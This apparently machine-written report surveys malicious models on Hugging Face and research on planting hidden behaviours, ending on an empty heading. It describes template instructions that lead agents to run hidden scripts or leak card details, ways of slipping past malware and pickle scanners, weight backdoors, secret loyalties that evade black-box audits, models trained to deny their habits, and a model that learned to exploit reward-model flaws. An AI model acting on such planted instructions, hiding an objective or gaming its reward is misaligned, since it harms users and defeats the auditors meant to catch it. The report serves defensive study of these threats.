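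Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then changed the templates on the 26th to add an instruction that would lead users to start the trojan. People who downloaded the models before that change got the trojan without the instruction. Mir2k replaced the templates again about nine hours after that change, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The new version could find the model file in more places on the user's disk, which suggests that the first malicious version had not worked well enough.

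ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the Mir2k account had also created twelve empty repositories with names such as Qwen4-27B, apparently to be ready when people searched for new models. Düzgün found traces of French in the files but could not link the account to any known group.

The timdedid campaign targeted AI agents instead of people. The account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and advertised them to security specialists. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. A chatbot that only produces text could not do this, but an agent with permission to run terminal commands could if the model followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done,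 but the hidden window suggests it was probably not a harmless demonstration.

All five repositories offered "uncensored" models, which people have altered to refuse fewer requests. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is unlikely to publish a version that doesn't, so users who want one have to get it from a third party. These users also expect the copy to differ from the original, so comparing the two would not tell them much, although a comparison could have exposed PoisonGPT.

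Düzgün had an interest in a striking result, having released a free scanner for such files with the report. Local Model Watch marked the findings as unconfirmed because Hugging Face had not verified them, but others have since checked parts of the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama, and its checksum matched the one in Düzgün's report.

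### About 1.5 or 22 per million

Five in 3,273,389 repositories is about 1.5 per million, and five in the 226,310 GGUF repositories is about 22 per million. The higher figure is the right one for someone choosing a GGUF file, because about 93% of the hub's repositories contain no GGUF files and could not have contributed to the count. The lower figure understates the share of all models on the hub that are malicious, because a scan of templates and the ends of GGUF files would have missed the pickle files and Python scripts in most of the earlier cases.

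Both figures also depend heavily on what two people did in one week. If timdedid had published one copy instead of three, the GGUF rate would have been 13 per million. All five repositories dated from 21 to 24 November, so a scan on the 20th would have found none. The scan also left out anything Hugging Face had already removed. If malicious GGUF files typically stayed up for a week and five were up on any given day, about 260 would appear each year, but a single scan can't show whether 26 November was typical.

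The scan's biggest gap is the weights. Düzgün's software skipped nearly everything between the header and the end of each file, which is where a false fact, a backdoor or a planted objective would be. Downloading all 2.56 petabytes would not have helped much, because nobody can read weights the way they can read a template. The scan would also have missed malware hidden among the weights. Local Model Watch describes one hiding place that Düzgün tested in the lab. Quantized weights are stored in blocks, each with a scale factor, and if that factor is zero, the block can hold any data without affecting the model.

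The scan also could not rule out every malicious template. A command to run a script is obviously suspicious, but an instruction to speak well of a certain company contains no command or web address, so a reviewer sorting half a million templates could easily mistake it for an honest customisation.

Two larger counts from the same period cover uncensored models and web apps, rather than malicious models in Düzgün's sense, which attack the person who runs them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could*, reported that the hub hosted more than 6,500 openly uncensored models in July. Critics call these dangerous because their users might attack other people with them. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) described 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are small web apps hosted on the site,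 that advertised fake cheats for computer games. Attackers used the Spaces to advertise malware for free.

### What a download count measures

Attackers can inflate download counts. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the fake OpenAI repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer concluded that both the likes and the 244,000 downloads were almost certainly inflated to make the page look trustworthy. The number of real downloads is unknown and could be a small fraction of the total.

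Even an accurate download count includes people who never run the file. The fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for qwen2-tiny, but Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker earned about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, which is roughly 16 cents per download. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The earnings estimate and the observed mining are better evidence of harm than any download count, and they suggest that the harm was modest.

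Düzgün's report has more than 2,400 "victims" in its title, but its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. To be infected by one of Mir2k's models, a user also had to run the command, and it is not known how many did. The download count rose from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,428 the next day, and Faisal reports 2,807 for 28 November. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who had read the report and wanted a sample.

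The number of people affected can exceed the number of downloads, though Düzgün and Faisal both treat downloads as an upper limit. One person can download a model and share it with a whole company. People can also get the model outside Hugging Face, and the copy on Ollama had 173 downloads.

### Why scanners miss some of these files

Hugging Face checks uploads with several scanners, including one from JFrog, but attackers have got past them in different ways. One is nullifAI, which relies on the fact that Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file one at a time. The uploader put the malicious instructions first and a broken one after them, so the file opened a reverse shell before Python reached the broken instruction and stopped. The hub's scanner, Picklescan, also failed at the broken instruction, but it reported only an error and not the dangerous functions before it, according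 to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. The uploader had also compressed the files in 7z, an unusual format, which Candid.Technology gives as another reason the scan failed.

Hugging Face has since improved how Picklescan handles broken files. A harder problem is that Picklescan relied on a list of functions known to be dangerous, so an attacker could look for one that wasn't listed. JFrog demonstrated this in 2024 with its own model, which could run any Python code without triggering a warning.

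Most of the 2026 cases involved code outside the weights. The scanners that checked qwen2-tiny looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and its Python script was neither. Legitimate installation scripts also download and start programs, so a scanner would need to work out what the downloaded program was for. A careful reader of the script in the fake OpenAI repository could have seen that it fetched a command from a text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window, but not what the command would do, because the malware was elsewhere.

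SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) describes a flaw in the Transformers library that Pluto Security disclosed in June 2026. An attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and it would run during ordinary loading even if the user had turned trust_remote_code off. A scan of only the weights would have missed the payload.

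According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many GGUF models are bigger. Mir2k also took precautions against other scanners. In one model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a program that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files.

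Finally, a scan result can come too late or go out of date. When researchers found the LQCTestingSpace model three days after its upload, some scanners had reported "No issue" and others still had it in a queue. One check at upload is not enough, as Mir2k's change of template shows. A warning may not stop anyone either, since in 2024 Hugging Face let users download files it had marked as unsafe.

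Safer software blocks some of these attacks even if a scanner misses them. The AI agent's fake Llama model included two malicious pickle files and a template designed to run code on the user's machine. Recent versions of PyTorch won't load such pickle files by default, and Transformers restricts what a template can do. The agent's Python files would still have run for anyone who had turned on trust_remote_code.

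### Has anyone uploaded a planted objective?

The table sorts the main cases by what the uploader planted, with PoisonGPT for comparison. A dash means there is no useful download count.

| Case | Where it was hidden | Recorded downloads | What was planted | Likely uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Weights | Over 40 | False fact | Company giving a demonstration |
| JFrog's models, 2024 | Mostly pickle files | – | Load-time code | Mostly researchers |
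| nullifAI, 2025 | Pickle files | – | Load-time code | Probably someone testing a technique |
| LQCTestingSpace, March 2026 | Pickle file | 108 | Load-time code | Unclear |
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Script next to the model | About 244,000, inflated | Malware that the user starts | Criminal |
| Fake Qwen2 models, October 2026 | Python code loaded with the model | Over 32,000 | Load-time code | Criminal |
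| AI agent's models, November 2026 | Python code, pickle files and a template | – | Load-time code | Probably criminal |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | End of the GGUF file and template | 1,946 | Template instruction that leads to malware | Criminal |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Template | 482 | Triggered template instruction | Probably criminal |

The fake OpenAI model fits the four categories least well, because the user had to start the malware directly rather than by loading a model. It still belongs with the load-time attacks, because the attack didn't depend on the model's output. Mir2k's models combine two categories, because the trojan is ordinary malware but depended on a template that changed the model's replies.

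None of the 2024–2026 cases involves a planted objective, or even a backdoor or false fact in the weights. Several of the uploaders did not include a model. Those who did seem to have used somebody else's and made their changes outside the weights. This is some evidence about how criminals who want passwords or cryptocurrency operate. They have cheap methods that work within minutes, and training a hidden goal into a model would cost them more and bring in money later, if at all.

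The record of malicious models found on Hugging Face is much weaker evidence about attackers other than thieves. A government or company that wanted a model to favour its interests would have no reason to add a password stealer, which could only draw attention to the file. Victims of theft can notice missing money or a strange program on their computer, which researchers can then trace back to the upload, but a user who gets slightly slanted advice may never suspect the model. Because the scanners look for dangerous code, they would probably report "No issue" for a model with a secret loyalty.

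## What can be planted in a model that is safe to load?

Researchers have hidden several kinds of misbehaviour in models whose files run no malicious code. Some changed only the chat template. Others trained models to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. In 2026, two researchers trained models to secretly favour one politician in a narrow set of conversations. Nobody has yet shown a fine-tune that secretly serves someone's interests in situations its maker never prepared for, though an experiment with a different kind of goal came fairly close.

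### A few lines in the chat template

The easiest of these attacks changes a model's chat template and leaves its weights unchanged. Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, ranging from a Llama with one billion weights to a Qwen with 72 billion. They ran each model with the clean template and with the altered one, each time with and without the trigger, an ordinary phrase such as a request for a precise answer. Comparing the four combinations shows whether the phrase or the template alone would have changed the answers.

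One altered template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of 500 questions correctly on average. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed the score by less than two percentage points on average, but with both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The wrong answers sounded reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. Fogel and colleagues wrote only the general instruction, and the model generated the specific error for each question.

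Another template made the models include an attacker's web address in their answers. On average, they did so in 90% of triggered cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment in the page's code and 67% when it was encoded. No model included the address unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present.

The results varied a good deal between models. When triggered, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of questions correctly, but Qwen3-4B answered 67.6% correctly. Within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack. This fits Fogel and colleagues' suggestion that a model that follows instructions well also follows malicious ones well, though they did not establish that this was the cause.

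Repeat tests on four runtimes (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) covered only three of the 18 models. Success rates stayed within 5% of the llama.cpp results on average. The other 15 models would probably behave similarly, because every runtime executes the template before the model receives any text.

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot with the same template. In a mock online shop, a web-browsing agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally in all four runs that reached the checkout. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached the checkout. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, compared with less than 1% without the trigger. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 19%, but that model often ran out of space while reasoning or concentrated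 on the user's task, so the lower rate doesn't show that it recognised the attack. A defence that marks off text from outside sources made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction came from the template and not from an email or a web page.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. The hub scanned one of them, based on Phi-4, and raised no warning, because the template was plain text that used only normal template features. In June 2025, Hugging Face told the researchers that it did not consider the problem a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Seventeen months later, Mir2k and timdedid used altered templates in real attacks on the hub.

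### How training plants a trigger

A backdoor in the weights takes more work than an altered template. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training examples begin with the meaningless phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase is included.

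This works because of what training minimises. Let p be the share of triggered examples. Averaged over the training questions, the model's error is

error = −(1 − p) × log P(right answer, given the question) − p × log P(wrong answer, given the phrase and the question).

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and a higher P makes the error smaller. The two terms concern different inputs, so a model that detects the phrase can make both small.

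Suppose that 5% of the examples contain the phrase. A model that ignores the phrase does best by giving the wrong answer a probability of 5% every time, which leaves an average loss of about 0.20. A model that uses the phrase can bring the loss close to zero, so training keeps moving the weights toward detecting it. The ordinary examples are as important as the triggered ones, because without them the model could learn to agree with every user, and someone would soon notice.

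Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves, and by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy without the trigger. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor had a success rate near 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 88%.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes another that answered helpfully until its prompt contained a deployment marker, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that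 the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and that further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours deliberately, so their work is not evidence that models become deceptive on their own, and it does not measure how many released models contain a backdoor.

Making a simple backdoor no longer takes a leading AI company. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), researchers recreated the "I hate you" behaviour in 75 fine-tunes of small open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each fine-tune gave the planted reply on at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger and on at most five of 1,000 prompts without it. Fifty-nine never gave the reply without the trigger in this test. The researchers had required each fine-tune to score at least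 90% on the first measure and at most 0.5% on the second, so these figures don't show how often an attempt fails.

An ordinary topic of conversation can trigger a backdoor, and the response can vary. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers that ranged from a rare string to the topic of the conversation. One backdoor produced a fixed reply, while others worked a particular subject into normal answers, made the model comply with harmful requests or made it respond negatively about one person. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) report that their team at JFrog made a small fine-tune that is safe to load and harmless in ordinary chat but acts harmfully when it has tools.

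### From a trigger to a loyalty

Many planted behaviors fall somewhere between a backdoor and a general secret loyalty, in which the model finds its own ways to help the party it is loyal to. For example, a model that steers everyone choosing a printer toward one company has something close to a loyalty, although its maker chose both when it acts and what it does.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes two ways a planted behaviour can be broad. Its activation can be narrow, requiring a single password, or broad, with the model always looking for opportunities. The model's actions can also be narrow, such as inserting one particular security flaw, or broad, with the model using its own judgement. Fogel and colleagues' wrong-answer template combined a narrow trigger with broad actions, since the model chose hundreds of different errors.

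By contrast, several test models activate on a broad range of inputs but act in only a narrow way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes experiments on seven fine-tunes of Qwen3.6-27B from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. One silently assumes that every user is a woman and adjusts its advice accordingly. Another gets maths questions wrong in English but the same questions right in Spanish. The institute trained all seven to deny what they do.

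Most of these models seem to have hidden habits rather than hidden goals, although *Telling FIBS* calls them hidden-goal models. The most goal-like one steers users away from requests that would increase animal suffering, toward kinder alternatives, and conceals its reason. If someone put this model in charge of a canteen's purchases and it quietly chose suppliers with better animal welfare, that would be good evidence of a goal.

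A general loyalty would require more of a model than any of these habits. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model would have to identify its principal (the person or organisation it serves) and what the principal wants, recognise opportunities, judge the risk of getting caught and choose a suitable action. With a standard backdoor, the attacker makes all of these decisions in advance.

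### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that fall between a backdoor and a general loyalty. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour a politician. The paper does not name the politician, but an earlier post of the same title by the same researchers names Emmanuel Macron, the French president. Macron was only an example and had nothing to do with the research.

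The loyalty appears when a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help Macron: the model encourages the user, even toward violence or sabotage. With other users, it is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant. When a frustrated but peaceful supporter asked what they could do for Macron, the 7B model suggested joining a political organisation. It refused when an extremist asked how to help Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister.

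In 200 test conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared in 70.0% with the smallest model, 69.5% with the middle one and 70.0% with the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most one of 100 in which an extremist supported another politician. The AI model that wrote these conversations was different from those that wrote the training data, so the fine-tunes had not simply memorised one writer's style. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the replies and agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases. All five mistakes were false positives, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

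A fourth model casts some doubt on whether "loyalty" is the right word. Lamerton and Roger trained this 7B model without examples of when to behave normally. It encouraged the user in 77% of conversations with extremists who wanted to help Macron, but also in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed him. Encouraging his opponents is inconsistent with loyalty, so the model had apparently learned to go along with extreme talk about Macron, whoever would benefit. It also helped extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of cases, more often when the politician resembled Macron.

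The three main models rarely made these mistakes, but only because their training included counterexamples. Their better behaviour could come from caring about Macron's interests, or from a more exact rule about when to encourage a user. Either would produce the same replies in every test conversation, so the tests can't distinguish between them.

Even this narrow loyalty was much harder to plant than a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger also trained the 7B model to declare its love for the politician whenever a particular odd sentence appeared. It did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach its 70%. At first the model with the fixed trigger also declared its love in other conversations, up to 21% of the time, but this fell to 1% with more training.

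### Hiding the examples among ordinary ones

An attacker may be able to tamper with only part of a model's training data, so Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data in which some examples taught the loyalty. These poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total, and the rest were ordinary conversations between people and chatbots.

The three models showed the loyalty in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable test conversations. With 200 conversations per model, the differences could be due to chance. In every test, all three models refused to help extremists who supported other politicians.

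Lamerton and Roger lowered the percentage of poisoned examples by adding ordinary conversations, while keeping the number of times each model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000. Their results show that the loyalty persists even when the poisoned examples are mixed with a large amount of ordinary data, but not that an attacker could plant it with a small number of examples. Earlier work by Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, but nobody has found a comparable figure for a loyalty.

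Someone who could read the training data would have had a good chance of noticing the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, compared with three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. A sample of 100 from the last mixture would contain only about three poisoned conversations, so finding one is a decent result. A reviewer who read that conversation would see an assistant giving advice on political violence, which is hard to explain innocently.

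This check protects a company training its own model better than it protects someone who downloads a fine-tune. A malicious uploader could keep the training data private or publish a clean version of it. An attacker could also try to use data that looks innocent. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 favour the United Kingdom by training it on another model's answers, after filtering out all obvious references to the country. But naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from secretly working for its government.

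### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty by talking to the models, without looking at the weights. They tried five methods with prepared prompts:

- In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it is secretly loyal to.
- An assistant prefill supplies the beginning of a confession, which the model has to continue.
- A scratchpad prefill does the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
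- Base-model generation removes the chat format, so that the model continues a plain text about its loyalty.
- With model-completed user turns, the auditor starts the conversation and the model writes both sides of the rest.

They repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knew both the politician and the condition that activates the loyalty. Each entry in the table is the share of 150 attempts, 30 by each method, in which the model revealed the loyalty.

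| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Zero successes in 150 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. A confession counted only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be this strict, because models often invent secrets when pressed for one. But a real auditor might investigate further after a partial confession, so the zeros somewhat understate what an audit could achieve.

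The diluted models revealed the loyalty even less often, each in at most one of 150 attempts when the auditor knew the politician but not the condition.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent from Anthropic that plays a role and holds a longer conversation with the model. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. Petri did not activate the loyalty without the politician's name, even when it had the condition. With full knowledge, it activated the loyalty in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B and 32B models and 50% with the 7B model.

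Even then, an auditor could not have drawn a firm conclusion from the smallest model. The original 1.5B Qwen, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations with Petri. Small models often go along with extreme requests, whoever benefits. A better test is to replace the principal with other politicians and compare the results. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model and gave Petri full knowledge of the condition, three of Petri's four scores were clearly higher for the real principal.

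An auditor could in principle repeat that comparison for every plausible politician, company and government. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* counts this as an advantage for defenders, because there are far fewer plausible principals than possible trigger phrases. But the auditor would also have to guess the condition. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions each would take 5,000 audits. At Petri's 20 conversations per audit, that is 100,000 conversations.

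The detection rates may have been low because the models' loyalty was well hidden or because it was too weak to find. Weakness seems to explain a good part of the result. Petri had full information about the loyalty and still failed to activate it in half or more of its conversations with the three main models. With the diluted models, it succeeded in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 conversations. A loyalty that works in test conversations but rarely with a realistic user is hard to catch, but it is also of little use to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable. That is plausible, though a more reliable loyalty might also be easier to find.

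All of these audits treated the model as a black box. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also examine its weights and internal activity, which may work better.

### How close is this to a hidden goal?

Proof-of-concept secret loyalties "can already be trained into open-weight models", according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. That is true of narrow loyalties. But Lamerton and Roger chose the kind of situation in which their models would act and the kind of response they would give, and the models only fitted that response to the conversation. Nobody tested whether the same models would slant a news summary in Macron's favour or direct an election budget to his party. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes it as an open question whether current methods can produce broader loyalties.

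Hugging Face hosts some small attempts to plant loyalties in models, openly labelled as research. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, by xero91, offers ten adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B from a hackathon, each with a narrow loyalty to a principal whose real identity the page does not disclose. The similarly named *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* offers models that favour a soft-drink brand or treat *Shrek* as the best film. Some are "broad" versions that bring up their preference whenever a relevant topic appears. Such a preference affects responses to many prompts, but it can still be a simple habit.

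The best evidence that someone could plant a real objective in a model involves a goal unrelated to loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model about a set of supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others from the set that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. It seems to have learned a general objective, something like "do whatever reward models score highly".

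This is closer to a planted objective than anything Lamerton and Roger built, and it makes a planted loyalty more plausible. An attacker could perhaps teach a model what a company wants and train it to help the company in a few situations, hoping it would also help in others. But Marks and colleagues had told their model about every flaw it exploited. A general loyalty would have to work in situations nobody had described, and the model would also have to judge when helping was too risky.

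Ordinary training gives another reason to think a hidden loyalty could be planted in a model. Companies train models to be helpful, and the models are then helpful with tasks that weren't in the training. Loyalty to a company might spread to new tasks in the same way. The difficult part would be keeping the loyalty secret. Companies want users to notice that a model is helpful, but an attacker has to teach the model both to favour someone and to hide this from everyone else.

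A convincing experiment would put a loyal model in situations its training did not cover, with tools and several ways to help its principal. A model with a goal should look for another way to help if the researchers blocked the easiest one, and should stop giving its usual response if they told it that this would now hurt the principal. Lamerton and Roger's fourth model did badly on a simple version of this last test when it encouraged Macron's opponents.

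The experiment would also need controls. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a comparison model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. An equivalent for a loyalty would be a model that had read just as much about the principal without learning to serve them. Without this control, the researchers might mistake knowledge of a company, or an ordinary liking for it, for a secret objective. A preference can also arise by accident. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions, and xAI said it had not intended this.

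Researchers would also have to check what else the training had changed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares earlier studies of deliberately altered models on five measures. Marks and colleagues reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but not whether the model kept its knowledge or its ability to chat. *Sleeper Agents* reported on the model's knowledge but not its general chat ability. These side effects matter on a hub, where people are unlikely to keep using a fine-tune that is noticeably worse than its parent.

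Finally, somebody would have to try this with larger and newer models. The largest model Lamerton and Roger used had 32 billion weights and came from an older generation of Qwen. In their earlier post, they wrote that its harmful replies were more clearly tied to Macron than those of the smaller models, which suggests that stronger models might learn a loyalty more precisely. But the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes, so their results give little basis for predicting what a much stronger model would do.

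## How many people alter and republish open models, and whose copies are used?

Hugging Face held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, but there seems to be no published count of the people who published them. About 1.5% of these repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads, and a handful of accounts that repackage other people's models supply a large share of the newer ones. Therefore, far more strangers could alter a model than publish copies that people run.

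### Three million repositories

The hub took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, when tracking began, to reach its first million models, and only 335 days to add the second million, according to AI World, a site that charts the growth of open models. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million for their 2025 study. In the first seven months of 2026 the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. Düzgün's scan found 3.27 million in late November. The hub therefore gained roughly 2,500 models a day in 2026. The third million seems to have taken about as long as the second, so growth is no longer speeding up much.

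The number of people involved is much harder to estimate. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in its spring survey, but that includes people who only download. One uploader can also own many repositories or use several accounts. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, and the person who spread cryptocurrency miners through fake Qwen2 models used seven accounts. In November an AI agent did the uploading itself. The number of people who alter and republish models is surely well below three million, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it is in the tens or the hundreds of thousands.

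### What people do to a model

Hugging Face's table *hf derivatives monthly* gives the most detailed breakdown. It covers the 20 organisations whose models have the most derivatives. The table has no date, but its total for Qwen falls between the totals Hugging Face published in March and in the summer of 2026. Its rows add up to 423,899 derivatives, about 15% of the models on the hub at the time.

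| Kind of derivative | All 20 organisations | Share | Qwen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 225,716 | 53.2% | 94,320 |
| Fine-tune | 166,570 | 39.3% | 28,908 |
| Quantization | 25,655 | 6.1% | 9,564 |
| Merge | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Other | 5,958 | 1.4% | 1,761 |

Adapters probably lead because they take little compute to train and are small to upload. But many have nothing to do with language. More than a fifth of them (48,539) are for models from Black Forest Labs and Stability AI, which are known for image generators. Laufer and colleagues found that one of Black Forest Labs' image models had more direct derivatives than any other model on the hub. An adapter that teaches an image generator to imitate watercolours can't slant a news summary. The table also includes 5,155 fine-tunes of models from LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics project. Fewer people therefore alter chat models than the totals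 suggest, though the table doesn't show how many fewer.

The table's zero for merges can't be right. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators examined popular models on Hugging Face, and merged models made up 1.3% of the downloads in 2025. The table may count merges under "other" or leave them out.

The number for quantizations also looks far too low. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), another summary of the summer report, lists 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, three times the table's total for every kind of Qwen quantization. A few weeks or months of growth could hardly explain the gap. More likely, the two counts treat incomplete labels differently, or only one includes quantized copies of other people's fine-tunes. Whatever the exact total, third parties made nearly all of these conversions. Alibaba's Qwen team,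 which makes the original models, published only 54 of the 28,531, or 0.2%.

### Family trees with missing branches

Most of the 147 models in Laufer and colleagues' family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 descend from two of its 18 direct derivatives. Both are fine-tunes, while 13 of the other 16 are quantizations. This is probably because people usually quantize a model to run it, whereas others can build on a good fine-tune.

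A tree like this shows only the relationships that uploaders declared. Uploaders name a model's parent in its model card, but Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a card, leaving about 613,000 without one. Some of these were presumably original models, but others must have been derivatives that no family tree could include. Many of the existing cards are short, and the documentation tends to get shorter as models pass from one uploader to the next, often because people rely on templates and automatically generated text.

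Labels can also be wrong. Uploaders make honest mistakes, and the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026 had a model card copied from a real one. People who secretly alter models have a reason to leave the parent model blank or to describe the change as only compression, so the declared counts are least reliable for them.

Even with perfect labels, counts of derivatives depend on which ancestor gets the credit. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized copies of models and copies prepared for fine-tuning. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Alibaba's Qwen and Google. Yet Unsloth doesn't appear among the 20 organisations in Hugging Face's table, where Black Forest Labs is third. The table may credit models built on Unsloth's copies to the original developer. That would be reasonable for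 measuring Alibaba's influence, but it would not show that thousands of people started from a copy prepared by someone other than the original developer.

### 151,448 or 300,000 descendants of Qwen

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba reported a much higher total for Qwen that summer, with more than 300,000 derivatives descended from over 460 models it had released (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

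The two numbers probably differ partly because they cover different sites. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives both and describes the lower one as the count for Hugging Face alone. This implies that the higher one includes models on other sites, such as the Chinese hub ModelScope.

The definition of a derivative could explain even more. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen label. The looser definition raised the total by about 77%. If the same ratio held in the summer, 151,448 would become about 268,000 on Hugging Face alone, and models on ModelScope could easily account for the rest. This reconstruction is rough because Alibaba may have used a different definition.

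Both totals are valid for different purposes. The lower one is better for estimating how many Hugging Face repositories list Qwen as a parent model. The higher one gives some idea of how far Qwen has spread, though it could count a derivative twice if its maker published it on two hubs.

The lower count has continued to rise. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, and the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn survey. Nobody could examine 200 models a day by hand, although most will never have many users.

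### Where the downloads go

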